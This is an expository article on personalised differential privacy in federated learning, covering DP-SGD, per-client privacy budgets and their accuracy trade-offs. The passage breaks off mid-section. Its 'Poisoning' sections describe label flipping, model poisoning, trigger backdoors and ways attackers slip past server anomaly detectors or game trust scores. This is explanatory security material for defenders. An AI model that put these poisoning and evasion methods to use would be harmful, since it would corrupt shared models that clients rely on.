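# Personalised differential privacy in federated learning and its robustness to data poisoning

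## Federated learning, differential privacy and data poisoning

Federated learning lets many parties train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each party, called a client, might be a phone, a hospital or a bank. It trains the model on its own records and sends a central server only an update, which is the resulting change in the model's parameters. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the name and the standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phone keyboards and photo apps in mind.

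The term "federated learning" now covers two settings, which Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, call cross-device and cross-silo. Cross-device training can involve billions of phones, most of which take part at most once, and the server cannot address them individually. In cross-silo training, between two and a hundred organisations take part repeatedly under known identities. The difference matters for anything that involves trust, because a server can hardly build up a record on a client that takes part only once.

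In federated learning, a client's updates can leak the data used to compute them. Differential privacy is the main formal defence against this leakage. A client can also damage the model it helps to train, which is called poisoning.

### One round of federated averaging

Three clients might train a model with two parameters, currently (1.0, 2.0). The server sends each client the current model. Each client runs a few passes of gradient descent over its own records, adjusting the parameters to reduce the error on those records. It then sends back the difference between its new parameters and the ones it received. The server averages the three differences, weighting each client by its share of the records.

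| Client | Records | Weight | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.1 | (3.0, 4.0) |
| 2 | 300 | 0.3 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| 3 | 600 | 0.6 | (0.0, 0.5) |

The weighted average is (0.48, 0.46), so the next round starts from the new model, (1.48, 2.46). Avent and colleagues estimate that, on real phones, a round involves 50 to 5,000 devices and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds.

Client 1's update is five times as long as client 2's, which need not mean that anything is wrong. One user's photos or messages do not resemble the population's, and a small dataset can produce a large update in an unusual direction. Such data is called non-IID (not "independent and identically distributed"), and it makes almost every attempt to tell a bad client from an unusual one harder.

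Raw data never moves in this scheme, but the gradients that are shared can still reveal information about it. McMahan and colleagues themselves noted that, in the extreme case of a text model that simply counts words, the non-zero entries of a gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes later attacks that recovered training data from the gradients of neural networks. The finished model can also leak information. In a membership inference attack, someone with access to the model tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data.

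### What ε and δ promise

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change what an observer sees. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let M be a randomised procedure, such as a training run that adds noise. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

If δ is zero, an output at ε = 1 can be at most e^ε ≈ 2.72 times as likely with the record as without it. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) derives from this bound that seeing the output can multiply an adversary's odds that the record was present by at most e^ε. An adversary who starts at 50% belief can therefore reach at most about 73%, and one who starts at 10% can reach about 23%. At ε = 10 the factor is 22,026, so a 50% belief can rise to near certainty.

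*Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (2026) also uses odds, partly because an agency can explain a multiplier to people deciding whether to take part in a study. The bound holds against a very well-informed adversary. In *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025), the adversary has every record except the target's and needs to learn only whether the target is in the dataset. Most real attackers know far less, so the bound is often pessimistic.

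The δ term allows for rare failures of the ε bound. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide from Google, recommends a δ far below 1/n for a dataset of n records. In the worst case, the procedure has probability δ, for each record, of printing something that only that record could have caused. An attacker could then identify, on average, δn records with certainty, which means one person exposed at δ = 1/n. With Gaussian noise, the guarantee weakens gradually rather than failing abruptly.

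There is less agreement on how small ε should be. Ponomareva and colleagues call ε ≤ 1 strong and ε ≤ 10 reasonable, and say that above 10 the number alone is not enough evidence of anonymity. They chose these tiers partly because stronger privacy lowers accuracy. The best private image classifier they knew of that used no extra data reached 32.4% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark at ε = 8, while the same network without privacy reached 76.8%. Such a large loss makes it appealing to give each client a personal budget, meaning a separate ε, instead of holding every client to the strictest one.

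### Clipping, then noise

The standard way to train a neural network under this definition is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Most software now uses the version that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*.

At each step, the algorithm draws a random batch, including each record independently with probability q. It computes a separate gradient g for each record in the batch and clips it, replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). This shortens any gradient longer than the clipping norm C to length C and leaves the rest unchanged. With C = 1, the vector (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The algorithm then sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. Finally, it divides the noisy sum by the batch size and uses the result to update the model.

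Each record's gradient is clipped before the gradients are summed, so adding or removing one record can shift the sum by at most C, whatever the record contains. This maximum shift is the sum's sensitivity. The Gaussian mechanism adds noise on the scale of C, which makes the sums with and without the record hard to tell apart. Ordinary deep learning often clips gradients too, but usually after averaging, when a single very large gradient could already have dominated the average.

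Because the noise scales with C, the privacy of a step depends on the noise multiplier σ and not on C. C does affect accuracy, because too low a value distorts honest gradients and too high a value adds unnecessary noise. For a single release with ε below 1, the classical formula is σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε. With δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε just under 1, σ is about 4.8, so the standard deviation of the noise on each coordinate is nearly five times the largest contribution any record can make. This noise is added once per batch, not once per record, so it does less damage when a batch contains thousands of records.

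Subsampling reduces the privacy loss from each step, because an observer who does not know whether a record entered the batch learns less from the result. If a step has a guarantee of ε for the records in the batch, its guarantee for the whole dataset is roughly q(e^ε − 1), where q is the probability that a record enters the batch. At q = 0.01 and ε = 1, this is about 0.017. The reduction requires truly random sampling, but Ponomareva and colleagues note that developers commonly shuffle the data instead and still report the lower figure. Random sampling is even harder with phones, since they check in when they happen to be charging, idle and on wi-fi. A family of algorithms called DP-FTRL needs no random sampling because it correlates the noise across rounds.

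Composition, by contrast, increases the total privacy loss, because every step releases something new about the same data. The simplest bound adds the losses, so 100 steps at ε = 0.1 give ε = 10. For Gaussian noise this is a considerable overestimate, and the total grows more like the square root of the number of steps. Abadi and colleagues tracked the distribution of the privacy loss more closely, with a method they named the moments accountant. At 1% sampling, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, they got ε ≈ 1.26 after 10,000 steps, where the best earlier theorem gave 9.34 for the same noise. The two values differ only in how they were calculated, which is a reason to check how an ε was computed before comparing it with another.

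### Whose privacy, and whose noise

Record-level privacy, the kind discussed so far, hides whether a particular photo or sentence was in the training data, but it gives much less protection to a person who contributed thousands of them. Ponomareva and colleagues give an example in which each user supplies at most 20 records, so a record-level guarantee of ε = 2 becomes ε = 40 for the user as a whole.

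Client-level privacy, which many papers call user-level, hides a client's entire participation. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) achieved it by redefining neighbouring datasets as ones that differ by all of one user's data, clipping each user's whole update to a fixed maximum length, and adding Gaussian noise to the average update.

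The three clients above show why this method needs many clients. With C = 1 and equal weights, their clipped updates sum to (1.2, 0.5), and noise with standard deviation 1 on each coordinate nearly hides this sum. The 2017 experiment averaged about 5,000 users per round, out of 763,430. Its next-word model matched the unprotected version's 17.5% accuracy at ε = 4.6 and δ = 10⁻⁹, using roughly 60 times the computation.

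An ε without its unit is therefore close to meaningless. NIST, the US standards institute, cites the lack of common standards as a reason for publishing *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), which explains how to judge vendors' claims.

Differentially private schemes also differ in who adds the noise. Under central differential privacy, the clients trust the server, which receives their updates without noise, clips them, adds noise once and releases the result. Under local differential privacy, each client adds noise before sending its update, so even the server learns little. However, each client adds as much noise as the server would add alone, and the errors accumulate in the average. Lyu and colleagues remark that participants who trust nobody will all want to add as much noise as possible.

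Distributed differential privacy is a compromise between the local and central approaches. Each of n clients adds only about 1/√n of the noise it would need under the local approach, so with 10,000 clients each adds about a hundredth as much. A cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation lets the server see only the total of the clients' noisy updates.

These arrangements differ in who controls the noise. A server that adds the noise itself can apply it to all clients, including dishonest ones. Abadi and colleagues' guarantee for a record holds even if an adversary controls all the others. When clients add their own noise, the server relies on them to do it, and an attacker who has taken over a client can leave the noise out, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Your Privacy My Cloak*. An attacker can do the same when record-level DP-SGD runs on the client's own device, a common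 set-up in this literature.

### Poisoning

In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a client's training data but lets its software run as usual. The simplest case is label flipping. If the attacker relabels every handwritten 7 as a 1, the client's update will push the shared model towards misreading 7s as 1s. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself, and so can send updates that no dataset could have produced.

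The averaging rule gives a model poisoner a lot of control over the result. Suppose client 1 in the table, which holds a tenth of the records, wants the average update to be (−5, 0). The other two clients contribute (0.18, 0.06) between them after weighting, so client 1 can get that average by sending (−51.8, −0.6). Lyu and colleagues note more generally that one compromised participant can move a plain average anywhere. Clipping would stop this attack, but a client could still send a modest update in a bad direction every round.

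Some attackers only want to degrade the model's accuracy. Others want a backdoor, a wrong behaviour that appears only on inputs with a chosen trigger. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them "bird". The trained model still classifies ordinary pictures correctly, but it labels a green car "bird" when the attacker adds the mark to the picture. Researchers measure such an attack by its success rate, the share of test inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's label.

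Malicious clients can also collude, either by coordinating within a round or by passing on what they learned to clients that join later. A single attacker can do the same by registering many fake identities, known as sybils. How much one malicious client can achieve depends on the setting. Among hundreds of millions of phones, it may never take part more than once, whereas in a group of five hospitals it takes part in every round and can adjust its attack as training proceeds.

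### What the server cannot see

A company that trains on its own servers can look for poisoning by searching the data for mislabelled or anomalous records, or by using a clean sample to find parts of the network that respond only to a trigger. These methods need the clients' data or something that resembles it, and a federated server generally has neither. It has the clients' updates, each a vector of perhaps millions of numbers, and must infer from them what kind of data produced them.

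Malicious updates are hard to identify because honest updates also vary. A clinic that treats a rare disease sends unusual updates because its patients are unusual, and a filter that discards outliers will discard them. Careful attackers also avoid sending outliers. Avent and colleagues cite work in which attackers who controlled 10% of the devices planted a backdoor despite anomaly detectors on the server, using updates that looked much like ordinary ones. Testing the shared model on clean data would not have helped much either, since a good backdoor does not reduce overall accuracy. If secure aggregation is in use, the server cannot inspect individual updates at all.

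A server can give each client a trust score, which estimates how reliable its updates are. Some designs also use this score to set the client's privacy budget, which determines how much noise the client adds. But the server computes the score from what clients choose to send, so an attacker might be able to earn trust by behaving well for a time, and so influence its own noise level.

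## What a personal privacy budget guarantees

Ordinary differential privacy gives every contributor the same ε. Personalised differential privacy replaces that number with a list, (ε₁, …, εₙ), in which contributor i has the budget εᵢ. Cyffers and Ziani (2026), in *Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets*, start from a fixed list. A randomised procedure M then satisfies the definition if, for every contributor i, every two datasets D and D′ that differ only in i's data, and every set S of possible outputs,

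Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^εᵢ · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

This definition differs from the ordinary one only in the exponent, which now depends on whose data changed. One training run can guarantee Ann ε = 0.01 and Bob ε = 1. If an adversary starts with 50% confidence in a guess about one person's data, seeing the published model can raise that confidence to at most about 73% for Bob, as under an ordinary guarantee of ε = 1, but only to 50.25% for Ann. *Have it your way* (Boenisch, Mühl and colleagues, 2023) adds a δ that is the same for everyone.

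A procedure that gives everyone the strictest personal budget, meaning the smallest ε, satisfies the personalised definition. When budgets differ between people, the procedure guarantees ordinary differential privacy only at the largest ε, so a developer who describes it with a single ε has to quote that one.

### Where the definition came from

Several groups arrived at the definition at about the same time, for different reasons. In January 2015 Ebadi, Sands and Schneider, in *Differential Privacy*, wanted a better way to track privacy budgets in databases that analysts query repeatedly. Suppose an analyst spends most of a shared budget on Monday, studying people with blood type AB-negative, who make up 0.6% of the population. Little is left for a study of smokers on Tuesday, even though Monday's study didn't use most smokers' records. Their system, ProPer, instead tracks a separate budget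 for each record and silently leaves a record out of any query that would exceed its remaining budget.

In *Conservative or Liberal?*, Jorgensen, Yu and Cormode (2015) started from surveys in which people ranged from "privacy fundamentalists" to those with only marginal concern. They let each user choose a budget, perhaps by picking "low", "medium" or "high" from a menu, where an expert has set the number for each option.

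They also found a way to turn any ordinary differentially private algorithm into a personalised one. The analyst picks a threshold t and keeps everyone whose budget is at least t. Anyone with a smaller budget enters the sample with probability π = (e^εᵢ − 1)/(e^t − 1), and the ordinary algorithm then runs on the sample at ε = t. A person's data can change an output's probability by a factor of e^t if they are in the sample and has no effect otherwise, so the overall factor is 1 − π + πe^t, which equals e^εᵢ. With t = 1, someone who asked for ε = 0.1 enters the sample about 6% of the time.

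In *Heterogeneous Differential Privacy*, Alaggan, Gambs and Kermarrec (2015) independently developed a version that lets a user protect some items in a profile more than others. Each item has a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1, and the bound becomes e^(εvᵢ). An item with weight 0 cannot affect the output, and an item with weight 1 gets the ordinary guarantee. Their mechanism shrinks each item's value according to its weight before computing the answer, then adds the usual noise.

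In *Variation of privacy loss (V)*, part of a doctoral thesis, Desfontaines treats the personalised and heterogeneous definitions of differential privacy as equivalent and traces the idea to an earlier informal version.

### Personal models, running balances and assigned budgets

"Personalised" has another meaning in federated learning, where a personalised model is one that a client has adapted to its own data. A client can have such a model under any budget, or with no privacy protection. *Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Differential Privacy* (Aldaghri, Mahdavifar and Beirami, 2021) combines the two ideas by letting each client choose its own ε and δ and later adapt the shared model. In the paper's simplified linear regression, adapting the model is the best policy even if the clients' data all follow the same distribution, because each client has its own data without noise, whereas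 the shared model includes the noise that protects everyone else.

A budget is also an upper limit, and a record's actual privacy loss can be smaller. In DP-SGD, a record whose gradients are always much shorter than the clipping norm loses less privacy than the limit allows, and some methods track that smaller loss for each record. Boenisch and colleagues call this tracking "accounting" and distinguish it from assigning each person a budget. The accounting methods they describe apply the same limit to everyone, and some continue training on the records that have not yet reached it. They expect this to add little accuracy, because the model tends to predict the remaining records well already. ProPer combines accounting with personal budgets, keeping both a limit and a remaining balance for each person.

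The inequality holds whether contributor i chose εᵢ, a regulator picked it, or a server derived it from a trust score, but a value the contributor didn't choose may not reflect what they wanted. People who choose their own value may accept too little protection, and Boenisch and colleagues suggest that a regulator should make sure that even those least concerned about privacy get enough.

### When the budget is part of the secret

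The definition allows i's data to change but holds i's budget fixed. A stronger definition would keep the budget private too, by treating it as part of the record. Changing a record from (x, ε) to (x′, ε′) could then alter the output probabilities by a factor of at most e^min(ε, ε′), whatever the new values are. Cyffers and Ziani give a short proof that this stronger definition removes any benefit from personal budgets.

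Let ε* be the smallest budget, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record. Let D″ be a third dataset in which that record has the budget ε*. D″ differs from D only in that record, and one version of the record has the budget ε*, so the output probabilities for D and D″ differ by a factor of at most e^ε*. The same holds for D″ and D′. Going from D to D′ therefore changes the probabilities by a factor of at most e^ε* · e^ε* = e^(2ε*), whichever record differs.

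If anyone could have chosen ε = 0.01, an algorithm would thus have to guarantee ε = 0.02 to a thousand people who were content with ε = 1. This holds even if nobody chose 0.01, because D″ is hypothetical and the proof works with any budget that a person could have chosen. The result applies to every algorithm, not just to averages. Cyffers and Ziani describe it as folklore and credit Kobbi Nissim, Salil Vadhan and David Xiao.

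To benefit from lax budgets under the swap definition, a system must therefore treat the list of budgets as public, or at least as fixed independently of the data. Jorgensen and colleagues assume that it is public, and warn that the guarantee may fail if a person's budget indicates anything about their sensitive values. They find the assumption reasonable when the budget depends on the person rather than the record. For example, a politician may want a strict budget for her browsing history because of her job, and a user can set a budget when joining a service, before any data exist. The assumption is harder to justify when a server recalculates a client's budget from the client's updates, because a change in the data can then change the budget.

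The privacy budget a person freely chooses can reveal something about their data. *Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand* (Chaudhuri and Courtade, 2025) gives the example of people who report their body weight, where the very heavy and the very light may well ask for more privacy. A program that prints everyone's budget satisfies the standard definition of personalised differential privacy because its output does not depend on the weights, but anyone who reads the list can guess who is very heavy or very light.

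Keeping the list private does not fully solve this. In another of their examples, everyone with a sensitive condition demands total privacy and everyone without it demands none. The mechanism weights people by budget and sets the noise according to those budgets. If at least one person lacks the condition, the output has no noise, so an observer who sees pure noise can infer that everyone has it. This mechanism also satisfies the standard definition.

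Economists and computer scientists who design markets for data encountered this problem earlier. In the auctions described in *Selling Privacy at Auction* (Ghosh and Roth, 2010), people state what a loss of privacy would cost them, and the stated cost may itself reveal the private fact. Ghosh and Roth proved that, in general, no mechanism that asks people for their costs directly can compensate them for that leak. *Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data* (2012) proposes a model in which people are paid for anything they reveal, including what they reveal by naming a cost.

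The budgets themselves can be partly protected. The mechanism of Alaggan and colleagues gives each weight its own guarantee as long as the profile stays fixed, but at the general ε rather than the stricter εvᵢ. A user who demands total protection for an item therefore gets only ε-level protection for the fact that they demanded it.

Boenisch and colleagues recommend keeping budgets confidential, but argue that disclosing them to whoever trains the model does not harm privacy, because that party already holds the data. This argument does not apply to federated learning, where the server does not hold the data and a client that declares its budget may reveal something new. The client could instead keep its budget secret and add its own noise, but Chaudhuri and Courtade point out that the server then cannot distinguish useful contributions from ones that are almost entirely noise.

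Their remedy is to compare datasets with and without a person, instead of two versions of the person's record. Adding someone with data x and budget ε may change the output probabilities by a factor of at most e^ε, so the guarantee protects the budget as well as the data. It also avoids the collapse to 2ε*, because replacing (x, ε) with (x′, ε′) now counts as a removal followed by an addition, which makes the exponent ε + ε′ rather than the smaller of ε and ε′.

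The protection is therefore weaker. An adversary who knows that a person took part may learn whether that person had a strict privacy budget and one kind of data, or a lax budget and another kind. The definition is still usable in practice because the sampling method of Jorgensen and colleagues satisfies it without requiring a model of how budgets and data are related.

### How much accuracy personal budgets buy

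Cyffers and Ziani measure the gain from personal budgets on the simplest useful task, estimating a mean. Each of n people holds a number between −1/2 and 1/2, drawn from the same distribution regardless of their budget. If everyone gets the same ε, the worst-case mean squared error is

1/(4n) + 2/(nε)².

The first term is ordinary sampling error and the second comes from the noise, which here follows the Laplace distribution.

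Suppose 1,000 people have ε = 1 and one has ε = 0.01. Setting the noise for the strictest person gives 1/4,004 + 2/(1,001 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0202. Dropping that person gives 1/4,000 + 2/1,000² ≈ 0.00025, about 80 times smaller. To get this improvement, the server needs only to pick a threshold τ, discard everyone whose budget is below it, and give everyone else the same guarantee of ε = τ.

The fully personalised alternative is the affine estimator, a weighted average plus noise. It first caps every budget at some level τ, then gives each person a weight in proportion to the capped budget:

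wᵢ = min(εᵢ, τ) / s, where s is the sum of all the capped budgets.

Changing person i's number can move this average by at most wᵢ. With Laplace noise of scale 1/s, the person's privacy loss is at most wᵢ · s = min(εᵢ, τ), which is within their budget εᵢ. The cap τ stops a few people with very lax budgets from dominating the average. In the example, the strict person gets a hundredth of anyone else's weight, and the error is about 0.002% lower than with simple dropping.

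Weighting can do better with other mixtures of budgets, and Cyffers and Ziani prove bounds on how much better. Each bound compares the best affine estimator with the best single threshold.

| Budgets | Largest possible reduction in error |
|---|---|
| One private level plus public data | Factor of 2 |
| Two finite levels | Factor of 4 |
| m levels among n people | The smaller of m² and (1 + log₂ n)² |

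The factor of 2 arises when the private and public data are about equally informative. With 10,000 people at ε = 0.001 and 12 people whose data are public, either group alone gives a mean squared error of about 0.02, and combining them roughly halves it. The advantage quickly disappears as one group becomes more informative than the other, because that group then provides nearly all the accuracy.

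With two finite privacy levels, the best threshold's error can be more than twice the affine estimator's. If one person has ε = 1/2 and another has ε = 1, the best threshold gives an error of 17/8 and the affine estimator gives 37/36. Neither is useful in this case, because always answering 0 would give an error of at most 1/4. Two levels allow at most a fourfold reduction in error, which is as useful as having four times the data.

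If the number of privacy levels is arbitrary, no fixed factor limits how much larger the best threshold's error can be than the affine estimator's. In the construction behind this result, one person has ε = 1, two have 1/2, four have 1/4 and so on. Whatever threshold the server picks, the number of people it keeps times the ε it guarantees them stays below 2, so the noise never becomes small. The affine estimator uses every level at once. With ten levels and 1,023 people, its error is about 0.025, against 0.5 for the best threshold, and this twentyfold difference decides whether the estimate is usable. But a gap this large needs budgets spread very evenly over a wide range. With three levels, such as "low", "medium" and "high", the gap is at most a factor of 9.

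Earlier experiments can make personalisation look better than this, partly because of what they compared it with. Jorgensen and colleagues predicted income from 100,000 US census records. When half the users were strict, their sampling method had about 36% less error than a threshold method. But their threshold kept only the laxest group, about 13% of the records in that test, and they did not look for a better one. For simple counts, they found that giving everyone the strictest budget was most accurate once that budget rose above about 0.08.

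Aldaghri and colleagues report gains of up to 9.27% over ordinary private federated learning when 5% of clients opt out of privacy. Their method also adapts the model to each client, so the gains cannot be attributed to the budgets alone.

It is not known how far the result for means extends to training. Averaging gradients is a form of mean estimation, but a smaller error in each average does not translate directly into a better model. Nobody has characterised the best personalised estimator even for linear regression, and with more than two levels, another estimator may beat the affine one for means as well. Cyffers and Ziani conjecture that the pattern holds more widely. Their bounds are at least a good reason to try a well-chosen threshold before more complicated methods.

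### What a threshold costs the people it excludes

People excluded by a threshold have perfect privacy, because the output does not depend on their data. Those who remain may get more privacy than they asked for, and an auditor has only one ε to check. In Cyffers and Ziani's model, the only drawback is a smaller sample, because everyone's data come from the same distribution regardless of how much privacy they ask for.

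When privacy budgets are related to the data, the estimate can be biased. Chaudhuri and Courtade give an example with 30 people. Ten hold the value 0 and demand total privacy, ten hold 1 and accept ε = 1, and ten hold 2 and demand no privacy. The true mean is 1, but a threshold at ε = 1 would average only the last two groups, whose mean is 1.5. One of their mechanisms uses a gentler weighting, which gives more weight to people with larger budgets but levels off as budgets grow, and it still returned about 1.6 on average.

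More data would not remove the bias either. Noise averages out as the sample grows, but they show that the bias approaches the covariance between people's values and their weights, divided by the average weight.

A different formula cannot always remove this bias. Suppose the task is to count the participants, and a person with ε = 0 joins. The distribution of the output must stay the same, so the count cannot be correct on average both before and after that person joins.

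In federated learning, a threshold may therefore exclude the same unusual clients that an outlier filter would. If the only clinic that treats a rare disease sets a strict budget, every example of the disease could disappear from training, and the clinic would receive a model that works badly for its patients.

Alaggan and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their system, which matched users of bookmarking and news sites with others of similar tastes. They measured recall, the share of a user's held-out items that appeared in the profiles of the closest matches. Users who protected their items most strictly had the lowest recall, because the system had little to match them on. More open users lost much less, with recall falling from 0.22 to 0.19 as the share of strict users rose from 20% to 80%.

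## How personal budgets are enforced during federated training

Personalised differential privacy limits how much each person's data may affect the model, but does not specify how to train within those limits. DP-SGD can adjust how often it samples a person's data, how tightly it clips their contribution, and how much noise it adds. Sampling and clipping can differ between people in the same batch, but noise cannot be set directly for each person because the algorithm adds it once to the sum of the whole batch.

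A trusted server can set all three controls. If clients instead add their own noise before sending their updates, the updates arrive with unequal amounts of noise, and the server has to decide how to combine them.

### Drawing some records more often

Boenisch and colleagues built personal sampling and personal clipping into DP-SGD in 2023 and called the result individualised DP-SGD. They designed it to protect individual records in central training, where one party holds all the data. A hospital in a federation could run it on its own patients' records.

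The sampling version starts from a bound on the privacy loss of a whole training run. The bound uses Rényi differential privacy, a variant of the definition in which the losses from successive steps simply add up and convert to an ordinary ε at the end. After I steps with sampling rate q and noise multiplier σ, the Rényi loss is at most

2Iαq²/σ²,

where α is a parameter that the accounting software picks to get the best conversion. Everyone shares the same I, α and σ, so a contributor with the Rényi budget Rᵢ can have the sampling rate

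qᵢ = σ √(Rᵢ / (2Iα)).

The rate therefore grows with the square root of the Rényi budget. To keep batches at their usual size, the rates must also average to the rate the developer already chose. Suppose two groups of equal size have Rényi budgets in the ratio 4 to 1, and the average rate is 0.01. Their rates must be in the ratio 2 to 1 and add up to 0.02, so the group with the larger budget gets about 0.0133 and the other gets about 0.0067.

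Accuracy improves because the algorithm adds less noise. If it applied the strict budget to everyone, it would sample both groups at a rate of 0.01. With personal budgets, it samples the strict group only two-thirds as often. Since privacy loss depends on q/σ, the noise multiplier σ can also fall by a third without exceeding that group's budget. The algorithm samples the lax group twice as often as the strict one, which uses up the lax group's larger budget under the same noise.

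With more groups, the software finds σ by searching. It starts with the noise the strictest group would need at the ordinary rate, then lowers it in small steps, recalculating each group's rate, until the average equals the ordinary rate. All groups then reach their limits at the same step. Each group's rate depends on the other groups' budgets as well as its own, which creates a separate privacy risk.

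The square-root rule applies to Rényi budgets, but people normally state their budgets as ε. For small ε, the equivalent Rényi budget grows roughly as ε², so the sampling rate grows almost in proportion to ε. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photos in ten classes, budgets of 1, 2 and 3 led to sampling rates of 1.2%, 2.2% and 3.1%. The noise multiplier fell from 3.29 to 1.97.

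Heo, Seo and Whang (2023), in *Personalized DP-SGD using Sampling Mechanisms*, independently developed a version closer to the threshold sampling of Jorgensen and colleagues. Their algorithm divides training into rounds of many steps. In each round it picks a new threshold τ and applies the same sampling rule to the remaining budgets, so records with less than τ left are less likely to take part. A low τ leaves part of the larger budgets unused, while a high τ leaves out more of the records with small budgets, so the algorithm searches for a τ that balances the two.

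The algorithm then deducts the round's privacy loss only from the budgets of the records it drew. This accounting needs checking because the sampling guarantee relies on a record with a strict privacy requirement having only a small chance of being drawn. A record that is not drawn in one round keeps its budget and can be drawn in the next.

### Clipping some records more tightly

The clipping version samples everyone at the same rate but gives each person a separate clipping norm. The noise on the batch has a single standard deviation, σC, where C is now the average clipping norm. A record with clipping norm Cᵢ can contribute at most Cᵢ, so its effective noise multiplier is σC/Cᵢ. Halving someone's clipping norm doubles their effective noise multiplier.

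In the example with two groups, the strict group needs twice the effective multiplier of the lax group. If the average norm is 1, the strict group's norm is 0.67 and the lax group's is 1.33. The shared σ again falls by a third.

Boenisch and colleagues call this scaling the noise, although everyone in a batch gets the same noise. Each group could instead have separate batches with its own noise level, but they found that this loses the benefit of sampling from the whole dataset. Personal clipping is also limited because a clipping norm only affects gradients longer than the norm. If a record with a lax privacy budget has a gradient of length 0.5, raising its clipping norm from 1 to 1.33 adds nothing to the signal, although the record still benefits from the lower noise.

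Personal sampling and personal clipping perform almost equally well. Boenisch and colleagues gave 34% of records a budget of ε = 1, 43% a budget of ε = 2 and 23% a budget of ε = 3. They based these shares on studies of how much people care about privacy. With every record at ε = 1, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 52.8%. Personal sampling raised it to 57.9% and personal clipping to 58.0%. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, both raised accuracy from 96.8% to 97.8%.

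More than half of the CIFAR-10 gain depended on retuning the training. With the ordinary run's settings, both versions reached only 54.9%. Retuning increased the number of passes over the data from 30 to 60 or 70, among other changes. Switching on personal budgets without retuning would therefore probably bring a smaller improvement than the headline figures.

The budgets also affected how well an attacker could tell which records were used in training. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, half the records had ε = 10, the stricter budget, and half had ε = 20. Boenisch and colleagues trained 512 models to prepare a membership inference attack, then measured how often it ranked a training record above one that was not in the training data. It did so 53.7% of the time for records with ε = 10 and 58.1% for those with ε = 20, compared with 50% for random guessing.

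### From records to whole clients

The same controls work in federated learning if the server treats each client's whole update as one record. *Federated Learning With Individualized Privacy Through Client Sampling* (Lange, Borchardt and Rahm, 2025) does this with personal sampling. In its method, individualised FedAvg, a trusted server samples each client with a probability that depends on the client's budget. The server adds noise once, when it combines the clipped updates, and the privacy guarantee is at client level.

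Training ran for 420 rounds, with about 30 clients in each. One dataset contained handwritten digits from 3,383 writers, with one client per writer. The CIFAR-10 photos were split among 500 clients, each with a different mix of classes. The privacy budgets were 1, 2 and 3 for the digits and 10, 20 and 30 for CIFAR-10, where models with the smaller budgets did no better than guessing.

| Share of clients at the strictest, middle and laxest budget | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
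|---|---|---|
| All at the strictest | 90.7% | 16.8% |
| 54%, 37%, 9% | 93.5% | 25.4% |
| 34%, 43%, 23% | 94.6% | 26.5% |
| All at the laxest | 95.1% | 30.1% |
| No privacy | 97.0% | 44.2% |

With the 34–43–23 split, personal sampling recovered almost nine-tenths of the gap between the strictest and laxest settings on the digits, and about three-quarters on CIFAR-10. It could not recover the much larger loss on CIFAR-10 from using differential privacy at all with so few clients. In the experiments, every client the server drew was available, which is unrealistic for phones.

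The server can instead vary the noise. FedHDP, a method by Aldaghri and colleagues, also uses a trusted server and client-level privacy. In each round, the server sorts the updates by privacy level, averages each group separately and adds the noise that the group's budget requires. It then combines the group averages, giving less weight to clients in the noisier groups.

In the experiments, 5% of clients opted out of privacy, and no noise was added to their updates. The ratio r is the weight of one private client relative to one who opted out. In a round with 100 clients and r = 0.01, the 95 private clients have a combined weight of 0.95 and the five who opted out have a combined weight of 5, so 5% of the clients have about 84% of the total weight.

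With ε = 0.6 for the private clients, this weighting gave 86.9% accuracy on the same kind of handwritten digits, compared with 77.6% for ordinary private training and 89.7% for training without privacy. Removing the noise from the clients who opted out but weighting all clients equally gave 75.9%, so the improvement came from the weighting. These figures are for the shared model before any client adapts it, so local adaptation does not explain the 9.27-point gain mentioned earlier.

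Lopsided weights like these do not always help. On a harder set of handwritten characters, r = 0.01 gave 74.9% accuracy on the server's test data, slightly below the 75.4% from ordinary private training, while r = 0.1 gave 76.5%. Aldaghri and colleagues found good values of r by trying several, and they acknowledge not counting the privacy loss from this search.

Lange and colleagues compared their sampling method with FedHDP by copying its set-up, with 95% of clients at ε = 0.6 and 5% without privacy. Their method reached 90.8% accuracy on the digits, against FedHDP's published 86.9%, and they took this as evidence that varying the sampling works better than varying the noise. But the comparison does not show which control is better, because they did not rerun FedHDP and the two systems differed even without privacy. Without it, their own model reached 97.0% and Aldaghri and colleagues'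 model reached 89.7%, so privacy lowered accuracy by 6.2 points with the sampling method and by only 2.8 with FedHDP.

### Combining updates that already contain noise

Hospitals that do not trust the server can run DP-SGD themselves and send updates that already contain noise. The privacy guarantee then typically covers individual records, and the server exerts control mainly through the weight it gives each update.

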